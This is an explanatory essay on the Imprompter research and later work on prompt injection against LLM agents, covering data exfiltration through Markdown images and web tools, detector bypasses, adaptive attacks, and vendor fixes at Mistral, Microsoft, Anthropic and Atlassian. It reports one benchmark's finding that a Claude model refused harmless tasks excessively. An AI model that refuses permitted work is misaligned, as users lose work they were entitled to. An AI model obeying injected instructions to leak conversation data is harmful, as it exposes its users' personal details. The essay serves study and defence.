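# What Xiaohan Fu's Imprompter research implies for the security of LLM agents

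## What the Imprompter study did

Imprompter is an attack on AI chatbots that seven researchers, most of them at the University of California San Diego (UC San Diego), made public in October 2024. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a computer can find prompts that look like gibberish to a person but make a chatbot collect the user's personal details and send them to an outsider. The chatbots it targeted were LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text, and an LLM agent is an LLM connected to software that carries out actions, such as opening a web address, when the model's output calls for them.

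The paper's example is a user named Alice, who wants a chatbot's help with a cover letter. She finds a prompt for this on a prompt-sharing site and pastes it into her conversation, although she cannot read it. The reply is empty, so Alice may well conclude that the prompt does not work and move on. Meanwhile, the chatbot has extracted personal details from the conversation and sent them to an attacker's server.

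The prompts in the study are a few lines long and mix fragments of English with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Hindi characters, stray punctuation and scraps of what looks like program code. A patient reader can make out single English words and the attacker's web address, but would have to guess at the instruction. The software developer Simon Willison thought this obscurity was the new part of the work. Willison (2024) explained in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that an attacker can more easily trick people into pasting a prompt from a marketplace if its purpose is unclear. The odd look would not necessarily put them off, because people already share machine-tuned prompts for harmless ends, and some of those are just as strange to read.

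### How text becomes an action

A language model on its own can only produce text. To let it act, a developer tells it which tools exist and the fixed format for calling them. A request for a web page, for example, might be the tool's name followed by an address in brackets. Other software checks everything the model writes, treats any text that matches the format as a tool call, and runs the tool, in this case by fetching the page. *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that users do not see this text, because the software processes it as a command and leaves it out of the displayed reply.

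The match depends only on form, so it doesn't show whether Alice wanted the address opened or a stranger's text led the model to request it. The model is no better able to distinguish these cases, because Alice's letter and the pasted prompt reach it as one continuous string. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, UC San Diego and other institutions, describes this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data as a fundamental vulnerability of language models.

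An agent can leak data by displaying a picture, which few people would think of as a tool. Many chatbots format their replies in Markdown, where asterisks around a word make it bold and a short code containing a web address displays a picture. To show the picture, the chat window requests it from the server at that address. The request includes the rest of the address, including anything the model has added to the end. If the model has added Alice's name and phone number, the server's owner can read them in the server's records, even if no picture comes back. Alice doesn't have to click on anything, and if the server returns a transparent picture, the reply looks empty to her.

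### Who attacks whom

Alice is the victim of a prompt injection, an attack in which text written by an outsider makes a model act against its user. In the indirect form, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls "agent hijacking", the attacker plants instructions in data that an agent may take in, such as an email or a website. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce text that its maker has forbidden, such as the code for a fraudulent website. Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish the two because people often confuse them.

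Makers train their models to refuse harmful content, and a jailbreak has to overcome that training. A prompt injection may not have to, because it can use an action that agents are supposed to take, such as loading a picture. Whether loading a particular picture is harmless depends on what the user wanted, and Fu and colleagues observed in their 2023 paper that general safety training usually has no information about an individual user's intentions. A model that is very good at refusing forbidden requests could therefore still leak Alice's phone number.

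### From altered images to unreadable text

Xiaohan Fu was a doctoral student in computer science at UC San Diego at the time, according to *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data* (Cluley, 2024). Six of the seven Imprompter authors had also worked on its direct forerunner, a 2023 paper. For that paper, they altered the pixels of ordinary pictures so slightly that the altered pictures scored about 0.9 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A model that received such a picture wrote the attacker's chosen tool call in up to about 98% of tests and went on chatting normally. The researchers tried five commands of increasing difficulty, from deleting the user's email to copying the conversation into the address of a Markdown image.

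The team ran all of this on a single open-weight model, meaning one whose internal numbers anyone can download. Results varied a good deal between runs, so they reported the best of three, reasoning that an attacker would also keep the best picture. They left for future work the question of transfer, which is whether a picture computed on one model would work on another.

*Imprompter* took up that open question and moved the attack into text. The team wanted a prompt whose purpose a person could not tell by reading it. The prompt also had to make the model write a tool call in exactly the right format, since the surrounding software ignores malformed calls, and it had to work on commercial products whose models the attacker cannot inspect.

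The format requirement was hard to meet because an attack that steals data has to produce a different web address in every conversation, whereas one that books a hotel can force the same command every time. The model must identify the important words, copy them and build a valid address around them. The team set two tasks of this kind. In one, the prompt had to make the model extract telling keywords from a conversation. In the other, it had to make the model extract personal data, such as names, contact details and identity numbers, along with a hint of the conversation's topic. The team chose web addresses to carry the data out because most of the agents they surveyed could open one in some way.

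The text attack is easier to notice than the earlier image attack in one way. The altered images left the conversation intact, whereas Alice gets an empty reply instead of the letter she expected. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a later paper on agents that use tools, distinguishes injections that the agent reports in its final reply from those it carries out while returning a normal answer. Alice's case falls somewhere between, because the empty reply gives her reason to suspect a problem but no sign that anything has left her conversation.

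### What the search costs an attacker

The prompts come from an automated search. A program starts with a draft and repeatedly swaps pieces of its text, keeping the changes that make an open-weight model more likely to write the desired tool call. This model stands in for the one inside the commercial product, so the two have to be similar. *Imprompter* adapted the search method from one that other researchers had developed for jailbreaking. Most runs took less than 24 hours per setting; among the published prompts, the quickest took about six hours and the slowest 44. The search needed one graphics processor (GPU) for the smaller models and three for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters.

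The attack is worrying for defenders mainly because it takes so little computing. A small criminal group could manage a day or so on one to three GPUs, and the finished prompt works in many conversations, so the attacker only has to generate it once. The main limit is that the attacker needs a similar open-weight model. The team said that transferring the attack may be impossible if no such model exists for the target product, and that attacking the product's model directly would probably be extremely hard.

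That limit has since weakened. In *Fun-tuning* (2025), Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, including Fu, computed prompt injections for Google's closed Gemini models by misusing a service for developers. Google restricted the service in April 2025. Keeping a model's weights secret still makes attacks harder, but a defender should not rely on it alone.

The same dependence shaped the choice of targets. A product qualified only if it could open web addresses or display Markdown images and its maker had released a similar open model that fitted on the team's hardware. Two commercial chatbots qualified, LeChat from the French company Mistral and the Chinese ChatGLM. The best prompts produced a valid tool call in most test conversations on both. Meta's assistant had no general tool for opening web addresses, so the team built its own agent around Meta's Llama 3.1. It built another around a small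 Google model that accepts pictures. Because the team picked products that met the conditions for the attack, the results show what can happen under those conditions but can't be used to estimate what share of chatbots was vulnerable in 2024.

### The threat model and its gap

*Imprompter* uses a threat model in which the attacker is an outsider with no access to the product's servers or its exact model, and both the user and the company that runs the chatbot are honest. The attacker needs only a server to receive the data and a way to get the prompt to the agent, such as a prompt-sharing site. The paper also names web pages and emails that an agent might read while working.

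The experiments covered only the first of these. The team took records of real conversations between people and chatbots, including a set about job and visa applications where the team replaced blanked-out personal data with invented details. They then added the prompt to the conversation as if the user had entered it. For the commercial products, a program entered the prompt through the ordinary web page. This matches Alice's situation, so the experiments are direct evidence for it.

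The evidence is less direct for web pages and emails. A prompt that arrives in a web page sits among other text and competes with the user's request. Some developers also train their models to give instructions from outside sources less weight than the user's own. The study did not measure whether an unreadable prompt would still work under these conditions or would fail much more often than when a user pastes it in.

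*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let instructions in an untrusted document or website enter the chatbot's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server in the address of an invisible image. Alice's details left the same way, but in this case the instructions arrived without anyone pasting them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which about 3% of indirect attacks (8,648 of 271,588 attempts) succeeded against 13 newer models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The attempts include every failed draft, so this rate doesn't estimate the danger from a single poisoned page. It does suggest that nobody should assume the much higher success rates for pasted prompts apply to email and the web without testing them there.

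### What the team concluded

Fu and his coauthors concluded that reading a prompt before using it does not protect a user. Earlier injections against real products were plain English instructions that a suspicious person could notice, but a reader cannot spot the instructions in the new prompts.

Fu and colleagues also argued that tricking a chatbot with text can cause data loss when the chatbot is connected to tools. In most of the failed attempts, for example, the chatbot printed a list of keywords from the conversation as ordinary text, which showed users only their own words and sent no data to anyone else.

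The obvious defences have drawbacks. An agent restricted to a few approved tools can resist the attack, but it can do less for its user, and the team doubted that companies would accept that limit for long. A filter that rejects text that a language model rates as improbable would miss some obfuscated prompts and block some harmless ones.

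## Laboratory tests of whether unreadable prompts can be detected

Fu's team claims that a person cannot tell what an obfuscated prompt does, but *Imprompter* contains no user study testing this. The evidence is the printed prompts, which readers can judge, and a score called perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Perplexity does not directly measure whether people can understand the text.

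In a footnote, the team concedes that Alice's prompt looks partly legible, but holds that this is only true once you know what it does. That is plausible, and a small experiment could test it by showing people harmful and harmless machine-tuned prompts and asking which ones they would refuse to paste. Until someone does that, the safe conclusion is that most people could not say what the prompt does, though some would still distrust it.

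A reader who knows several languages would also recognize more. In three of the published prompts, the German word for "not" and the Chinese words for "above" and "output" appear roughly where their English equivalents were in the search's starting draft.

### Do models have a hidden language?

Fu offered an explanation to WIRED magazine in October 2024. He hypothesized that language models learn relations between tokens (the words and word fragments they read) that go beyond natural language, almost as if the models understood a language of their own.

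Some evidence supports his hypothesis. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues replaced ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that drew similar behaviour from a model. Many of these twins also worked on other models, so the effect is not a quirk of one model. However, the foreign words in the Imprompter prompts suggest a more mundane explanation. A model trained on many languages and a great deal of messy text may piece the instruction together from fragments. That cannot be the whole explanation, because strings of random tokens with no meaning in any language can also make an attack more effective. The hypothesis remains open, but a defender doesn't need to settle it, since a filter only has to detect that the text is odd.

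### What perplexity measures

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well it did:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens. If the model assigned a probability of one in ten to each token in the text, the perplexity would be 10. Fu's team scored its prompts with Llama 3.1 70B, which gives ordinary prose a perplexity below 10. For comparison, the team also wrote six plain English prompts that openly asked for the same thing. The table pairs each plain prompt with the optimised prompt that had the highest tool-call rate for the same target. *Imprompter* reports these results for open-weight models run on the team's own machines.

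| Data sought, model and tool | Plain prompt: perplexity | Plain: tool-call rate | Optimised prompt: perplexity | Optimised: tool-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, Mistral Nemo, image | 260 | 86% | 5,413 | 90% |
| Keywords, GLM-4, browser (query form) | 281 | 32% | 39,211 | 92% |
| Keywords, GLM-4, browser (path form) | 281 | 64% | 13,168 | 87% |
| Keywords, GLM-4, image | 117 | 0% | 8,009 | 90% |
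| Keywords, Llama 3.1 70B, browser | 616 | 72% | 56,927 | 82% |
| Personal data, Mistral Nemo, image | 110 | 40% | 7,489 | 100% |
| Personal data, GLM-4, image | 110 | 52% | 15,877 | 92% |

The twelve optimised text prompts scored between 1,905 and 56,927. A filter with a cut-off at 1,000 would have blocked all of them and let every plain version through. The team did not test such a filter, so this conclusion rests only on their reported scores.

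The arithmetic still shows what the attacker would lose by going back to plain English. On Mistral Nemo the loss is small when the target is keywords, since the plain prompt already worked in 86% of conversations. On GLM-4 with images, the loss is total. A filter would also force the attacker to use text that Alice can read, and she might well decide not to paste a prompt that asks for her name and card numbers. This second benefit doesn't apply when the text is in a web page that only the agent reads.

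Lowering the cut-off to 100 would catch the plain prompts too, but it would probably also flag harmless messages. The plain prompts score well above ordinary prose even though anyone can read them, presumably because they contain a web address and code-like symbols, which many harmless messages also contain.

How much text the filter scores at once also matters. Suppose 50 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,413 sit inside 950 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 10. The whole message then scores about 14 and passes a filter with a cut-off of 1,000. To catch the gibberish, the filter has to score short stretches separately and act on the highest score.

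### The two objections to filtering

Fu's team claims that some obfuscated prompts have low perplexity and would get past a filter, citing a 2021 paper by Kuribayashi and colleagues. *Lower perplexity is not always human-like* tests whether models with lower perplexity also predict human reading behaviour better, and finds that this pattern, established for English, does not hold for Japanese. The paper does not demonstrate a low-perplexity prompt that hides its purpose, which is the evidence the claim needs. The claim may still be right, but the citation gives it little support.

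The claim that a filter would also block harmless prompts is better supported. The team cites *Prompts have evil twins*, whose unintelligible prompts imitate ordinary, harmless ones, so a filter that rejects gibberish would reject these too. How much this matters depends on how many people use such prompts, and the team gives no count.

Both objections also apply to the team's own method. *Imprompter* treats a perplexity far above that of ordinary language as proof that a prompt is obfuscated. That inference is unreliable if perplexity is a poor guide to what people can read.

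### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the fullest later test of such filters, in which Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried eight defences on Gemini models. The paper cites Imprompter twice, as an example of attacks whose instructions people cannot interpret and as evidence that models in production remain open to manipulated input.

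Their set-up also covers a case that the 2024 experiments left out, in which the attacker's text arrives in data that the agent fetches. In the main comparison, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar entry that contains the attack. The user's passport number appears earlier in the conversation, and the attack succeeds if the model copies the number into the calendar event with a tool call. Two of the three automated attacks produced readable prose. The third appended random tokens to a readable request, so it only partly resembles the Imprompter prompts.

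In tests on Gemini 1.5 models, the researchers set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless emails. It caught 75% of the random-token attacks on Flash and 69% on Pro, but none of the readable attacks. In the calendar test on Gemini 2.0, with the filter set to the same false-alarm rate, the best random-token attack still succeeded in 97.8% of conversations.

The catch rate counts all the attack texts that the search produced, whereas the success rate is for the best one alone, so these results don't contradict each other. An attacker who generates a dozen prompts and finds that the filter stops nine can send one of the other three to everybody. Imprompter's prompts are unreadable throughout and would probably be easier to catch than a readable request with an unreadable ending, though these studies didn't compare the two.

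Shi and colleagues then repeated the search with each defence switched on. This is an adaptive attack, meaning it is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attacks on Gemini 2.0.

| Defence | Attack prepared without the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections added to the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Marker tokens threaded through untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
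| Another model paraphrases untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The same model checks for an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Second model judges the fetched text and the reply | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Second model judges the user's request and the reply | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Against the perplexity filter and one of the classifiers, the adaptive attack did worse than the attack prepared without those defenses. The researchers suspect this is because a defended model gives the search poor feedback. A real attacker would use whichever prompt works, so the higher figure in each row is the one to plan for.

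The most successful defence gives a second model only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, without the attacker's text, and has it judge whether the two fit. Sending an email, for example, would not fit a request to summarise one. The check is weaker when the attacker wants something close to the user's own request, such as forwarding mail to a different address. It would also be weak in Alice's case, because she pasted the attack herself and the attacker's instruction would look like part of her request. The team did not study how often the check blocks legitimate actions.

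### Detectors that read the text

Some detectors check whether a suspicious text can hijack a language model. In known-answer detection, the detector tells a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore whatever follows, then gives it the text. If the model does not repeat the word, the text has presumably hijacked it, and the detector reports an injection. One version trains the detection model to be especially easy to hijack, which gave near-perfect results against the attacks known at the time.

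This check is flawed because the model receives the secret word and the suspicious text together. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) wrote injections that instruct the model to pass the check if one is present and carry out the attack if not. Detection fell to as little as 1.5%, while the injections succeeded up to 88% of the time. The attack needed no access to the model's internal numbers and no automated search. Training the detector to obey injected text more readily made detection worse, because the detector then obeyed the instruction to pass the check.

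Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they broke twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. Most of those defences had rates near zero in their original evaluations. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

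An attack can also get past a detector by delaying its action. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied readable instructions that tell an agent to act only when a later condition is met, such as the user saying thanks. They planted these instructions in a software project file and had nine production agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, read it. The delayed instructions succeeded in 43 to 83% of trials, while direct commands with the same aim succeeded in at most 3%, even though both were given the same two turns of conversation.

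Each agent had only 30 trials, so a measured rate of 43% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 27% to 61%. Most of the agents also ran on small, cheap models. A larger test on seven models, with 896 matched pairs of prompts, found a smaller gap, with models carrying out 16.5% of dormant instructions and 2.4% of direct ones. The models differed widely. Grok-4.20 carried out none of the direct instructions and 34.2% of the dormant ones, while two Qwen models stayed at 2.1%.

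Perplexity is the wrong test for this attack because the text is ordinary English. Classifiers built to recognise injections also did poorly. Szczepaniak and colleagues report the best catch rate at 1% false alarms as 52.7% in one place and 18.8% in another, and at either rate many attacks would get through. Their own detector, trained on dormant prompts, cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% while flagging about 5% of harmless text. They say they have not hardened it against an adaptive attacker, and the record of earlier detectors is a reason to wait for that test before relying on it.

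Anyone who opened the project file could have understood the instruction immediately, but people have agents read files so that they don't have to open them. Obfuscation helps an attacker most when the prompt passes through a person before reaching the model, as it did with Alice.

### Reaching closed models

An attacker with no similar open-weight model to search on needs another way to tell whether a change to the prompt has helped. *Fun-tuning*, the later paper by Fu and others on attacking Gemini, used Google's service for customising the model. The service returned a training score for the examples a developer uploaded, and that score was informative enough to guide a search. On a standard set of prompt-injection tests, the resulting attacks succeeded 65 to 82% of the time.

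An attacker may also not need that service. Shi and colleagues cite the work as a reason to assume that outsiders can approximate a model's internal scores. One of their attacks used only the model's final replies and had another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. In most settings it succeeded in nearly every conversation, usually within a few thousand queries. They put the cost of a highly successful prompt against Gemini 2.0 Flash below $10. These prompts are in fluent English because a language model writes them, so they pass a perplexity filter.

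### How current models stand

Developers have had more success in training models to ignore injected instructions, especially unreadable ones. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against its predecessor. The success rate of adaptive random-token attacks fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar test and from 74.8% to 4.2% in a similar email test. Readable attacks declined less, and the strongest still succeeded in 53.6% of the email conversations and 94.6% of the calendar ones. Adding a warning after the untrusted text reduced the calendar figure to 6.2%.

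When the Gemini team replayed 1,799 old attack prompts, the success rate dropped from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Those results alone would have led the team to overestimate the newer model's security. Only new, adaptive attacks revealed how vulnerable it still was.

Training has since improved. Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, 2026) trained an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on injections that another model had refined over as many as 240 attempts each. The training rewards the model for answering as if the injection were not there. They then gave an adaptive attacker 800 attempts at each of 80 agent tasks. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier training method and 81.3% for the untrained model. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

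Chen and colleagues left attacks that require a model's internal numbers out of their main tests because, they argued, these attacks produce unreadable text that perplexity filters easily stop. The Gemini results suggest that this is optimistic, at least for prompts that are only partly unreadable. Chen and colleagues' method also depends on telling the agent which text to distrust. They count a copied paragraph as untrusted, but an ordinary chat window cannot mark one. The model would receive Alice's pasted prompt as her own words, so the training would not apply.

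Commercial models have improved too. On a benchmark of 1,838 fixed attacks in realistic agent tasks, the SecPO model followed the injection in 7.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20.8%. The benchmark's makers reported 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in different agent software, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and both commercial models have newer successors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported further progress during 2026. Chen's team does not consider the problem solved, partly because some of the resistance comes from refusing legitimate work. In one agent benchmark, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks, against 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and the researchers attributed much of the gap to Claude's excessive refusals.

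The attacks that still beat the SecPO model look more like plausible lies than gibberish. Many present the attacker's action as a step the user's task requires, such as an extra file that a project supposedly needs before its tests will pass. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on the larger benchmark, the model also finished the user's task, so there was no empty reply like the one Alice saw to suggest a problem.

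## What deployed chatbots showed about tools and rendered output

A model that obeys an attacker's prompt does Alice little harm until her details reach the attacker's server. That requires an outbound channel, which is any route that can carry an agent's output to an outside server, such as a loaded image, a fetched URL or an email. Fu's team tested the channel in Alice's story, the Markdown image, on two public chatbots in 2024.

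### The tests on LeChat and ChatGLM

For the personal-data tests, the team used 25 of its job and visa conversations that it had not used in the search for prompts. Each contained an average of 7.4 personal details. The team ran each conversation once per prompt.

A valid tool call here is the code for an image at the attacker's address. Precision is the share of extracted items that were personal data, and recall is the share of the personal data present that the model extracted. The first three columns of figures come from *Imprompter*, and the last is the tool-call rate multiplied by recall.

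| Product and prompt | Tool-call rate | Precision | Recall | Share of all personal data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, unreadable | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% | 41% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% | 21% |
| ChatGLM, unreadable, version A | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM, unreadable, version B | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% | 58% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% | 19% |

The team calculated precision and recall only for conversations with a valid tool call, so a prompt that seldom works can still score well on both. On LeChat, the plain prompt sent 48.2% of the personal data when it worked, but it sent nothing in 14 of the 25 conversations. The unreadable prompt sent a little less each time, 41.2%, but worked in all 25. Overall, the unreadable prompt therefore sent about 41% of the personal data (1.00 × 41.2%), or roughly three details per conversation, while the plain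 one sent about 21% (0.44 × 48.2%), or roughly one and a half.

With 25 conversations, a measured rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. The gap between 25 successes and 11 is still too wide to be due to chance. But the comparison was with one plain prompt, which the team had not tuned for either product. An attacker might have narrowed the gap by spending an afternoon rewording it.

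On ChatGLM, Version A triggered the image in 24 of 25 conversations but stole no personal data, because the model always sent a single term copied from the prompt. Version B did far better on the product than in the laboratory, where its recall had been 16.8%. The team suspects that ChatGLM runs a larger and quite different model from the open one used to search for the prompts. A weak attack result on an open-weight model therefore gives defenders little assurance that a product built on a related model is safe. An attacker can open an account and try several prompts on the product.

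The team also tested prompts that extract keywords, using 98 general conversations. On LeChat, the tool-call rate was 84.7%, and 70.1% of the extracted words came from the conversation. On ChatGLM, the figures were 99.0% and 62.5%. This precision was lower than in the local tests, which the team attributes to the products' replies. They often contain code blocks and search results, which were missing from the conversations used to optimize the prompts. Daily usage limits kept the team from running the plain-language versions of these prompts, so only the personal-data tests show what the unreadable text added on a live product.

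### Where "nearly 80%" comes from

The abstract of *Imprompter* reports a success rate of nearly 80% for the LeChat attack, and the introduction reports 80% precision on that product. However, the detailed results for LeChat show a precision of 70.4%. The figure closest to 80% is 79.8%, the precision of the same prompt in the local test on Mistral Nemo.

Others then repeated the number without defining it. Cluley, for instance, reported a success rate of nearly 80 percent "at extracting personal data". This means that about four in five of the items sent were personal data, but a reader could easily think that the attack steals data from four in five users, or that it takes four fifths of what they have written.

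The figure is somewhat low even as a measure of precision, because the prompt is designed to extract the subject of the conversation as well as the personal details, and the team counted the subject as an error. A message with a name, a phone number and the words "applying for a US visa" would score 67%, although a thief could use all three.

Pasting the prompt into LeChat in early September 2024 was almost certain to leak at least one detail from the conversation, and on average leaked about two fifths of the details. Nobody has measured how many people would paste it, so the success rate per user is unknown.

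### Mistral's fix

Fu's team told Mistral about the flaw on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity, and by 13 September it had stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside servers. The team confirmed that the fix worked.

Mistral's *Changelog* entry for that day names Fu and his coauthor Earlence Fernandes as the people who reported the method. According to the entry, users had to copy and paste the prompt themselves and also give the model personal data, and no user was affected. The first claim is correct for everything the team tested, and that requirement does make an attack harder, though obfuscating the prompt reduces the difficulty. The second claim is harder to assess because the image request bypasses Mistral's servers. The company would have had to search stored replies for suspicious addresses, and Mistral doesn't explain in the entry how it checked.

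ChatGLM's developers were slower to respond. The team first wrote to them on 18 September and, according to Cluley, heard back on 18 October after repeated attempts through several channels. The developers said they had begun working on the problem. The paper is dated 19 October and includes the prompts that worked on ChatGLM.

The image channel was already known. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* recounts that Microsoft closed it in Bing Chat and Anthropic closed it in Claude in 2023, while OpenAI had at that point declined to fix it in ChatGPT. LeChat therefore had a vulnerability that two competitors had already fixed, and the new prompts gave Mistral a reason to fix it too.

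### Why the fix holds, and what it leaves open

Mistral's fix works however the prompt is worded, because it doesn't need to recognise the prompt. The model may still write Alice's phone number into an image address, but the chat window doesn't load the image, so her browser sends no request. The rule only checks where an image comes from, which avoids the guesswork about a text's meaning that filters require.

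Microsoft (2025) calls such a measure deterministic because it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the model's behaviour is partly random. A classifier or a warning in the prompt is probabilistic because it makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Microsoft prefers deterministic measures where possible, and it blocked Markdown images in its products after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak.

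The guarantee covers one channel. Microsoft lists three others that researchers have demonstrated or that follow from the same design:

- A clickable link can carry data in its address, though the user has to click it.
- A tool can send data directly, for example by writing to a public code repository.
- A tool can also leak indirectly. If an outsider can observe whether the agent called it, the call itself reveals one bit of information.

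The most obvious gap in blocking images is tools that open web pages. In *Imprompter*'s local tests, the four prompts aimed at a browsing tool had tool-call rates of 79 to 92%. Blocking images would have stopped none of these calls, because the agent's software opens the address itself without needing to display anything on the user's screen.

Those prompts were meant to extract keywords rather than personal data. The team did not try the browsing tool on the live ChatGLM. Meta's assistant was more broadly protected at the time because its software removed any web address the model wrote.

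The difference also affects who can notice a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. A crafted email made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in any log on the user's computer or at their company. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

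### LeChat again, by email

Mistral's defence in 2024 relied partly on the fact that the user had to paste the prompt. A later attack on LeChat did not require this, because the attacker's instructions arrived in an email that LeChat read for its user. The attack sent conversation data, along with the victim's IP address and browser details, to an address the attacker controlled. A researcher disclosed it on 27 August 2025 to 0DIN, a programme founded by Mozilla that pays people for finding flaws in AI models.

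The public notice, 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, appeared in March 2026. It gives few details and does not identify the outbound channel. The leaked browser details suggest that the request came from the user's own browser, as it would with an image or a link, rather than from Mistral's servers. The 2024 block never covered links, but if the request came from an image, the block had a gap or no longer applied everywhere. 0DIN rated the severity low and described no fix, and Mistral recorded none in its changelog between August and early December 2025.

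### EchoLeak and the limits of an approved list

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It put at risk anything Copilot could read on the user's behalf, including emails and internal files. The attacker had to email the victim, and the victim had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email. The victim did not have to click or paste anything.

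The data left through a Markdown image, even though Microsoft had set Copilot's web page to load images only from a list of approved addresses. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from elsewhere on request. The browser contacted that service, as the rule allowed, and the service contacted the attacker. A list of approved addresses can therefore still let data out if any service on it forwards requests elsewhere. Mistral's ban on outside images is cruder, but it leaves fewer such services to check.

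Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published its notice on 11 June. The fix took about four months, compared with four days at Mistral, though Microsoft had several failed protections to repair. According to the record in GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, Microsoft said an unauthorised attacker could "disclose information over a network". Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

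Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing real data theft from a production system. They overlook the LeChat tests of September 2024, in which a live product sent data to an outside server. EchoLeak was an advance because the victim did not have to handle the prompt. Its email also read like ordinary business correspondence rather than gibberish, which was enough to get past Microsoft's injection detector.

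Microsoft has continued to publish notices about Copilot leaks. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is dated 7 May 2026. In a separate notice, Microsoft describes another 2026 flaw as a command injection that could disclose information, and says it has already fully mitigated the flaw on its servers. The notices show that customers have nothing to install, but they don't establish that the image channel was responsible.

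### Web tools in 2026

Two cases from 2026 concern agents that open web pages. On 9 July, Paul (2026) showed in *The Memory Heist* that the ordinary Claude chat app could be made to send out his name, employer and hometown without any sign in the conversation. The app gives its model a summary of the user's recent chats and lets it search the full history. The attacker could therefore reach details the user had mentioned months earlier, whereas the LeChat prompt of 2024 could take only details from the current conversation.

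The data left through Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which Anthropic had restricted. The tool opens an address only if the user typed it, a web search returned it, or a page Claude has already fetched links to it. Claude therefore could not add a phone number to the end of an address, as LeChat had done. But the owner of a page chooses its links and can see which ones Claude follows, so Claude can leak information through its choice of links. Microsoft had listed this kind of indirect leak a year before.

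Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, wrote that the tool's design had impressed him and that Paul had found a security hole in it. The hole is awkward to close because browsing is mostly following links. Letting Claude open only addresses the user had typed would stop the leak but make the tool much less useful.

Atlassian's assistant Rovo had no comparable restriction. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, its tool for opening web addresses accepted any address the agent composed, including one with company data attached. The attack's instructions came from a file the user had uploaded. Rovo works across Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's products for tracking tasks and sharing documents, and both tickets and documents were at risk.

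Switching off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent the attack, because the setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens results. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which gave an attacker a second channel for extracting data. The only account of the exchange with Atlassian comes from PromptArmor, which sells security services. It says it reported the flaws on 23 May, received a case number and thanks, and heard nothing more despite following up for over two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its account.

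### What case reports cannot measure

Each of these reports shows that a particular product could leak data through a particular channel, but they don't measure how often attackers try this or succeed. Researchers publish the attacks that worked, usually after repeated adjustments, and seldom count the failures. Paul, for example, tried several cover stories that Claude treated as suspicious before one worked.

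Totals of reported cases have the same weakness. Willison's collection of such attacks had reached 45 posts by July 2026, which shows that cases keep appearing but also reflects how many people are looking for them. Microsoft says that indirect prompt injection is among the most widely used techniques in the AI flaws people report to it, but most reports come from researchers rather than victims.

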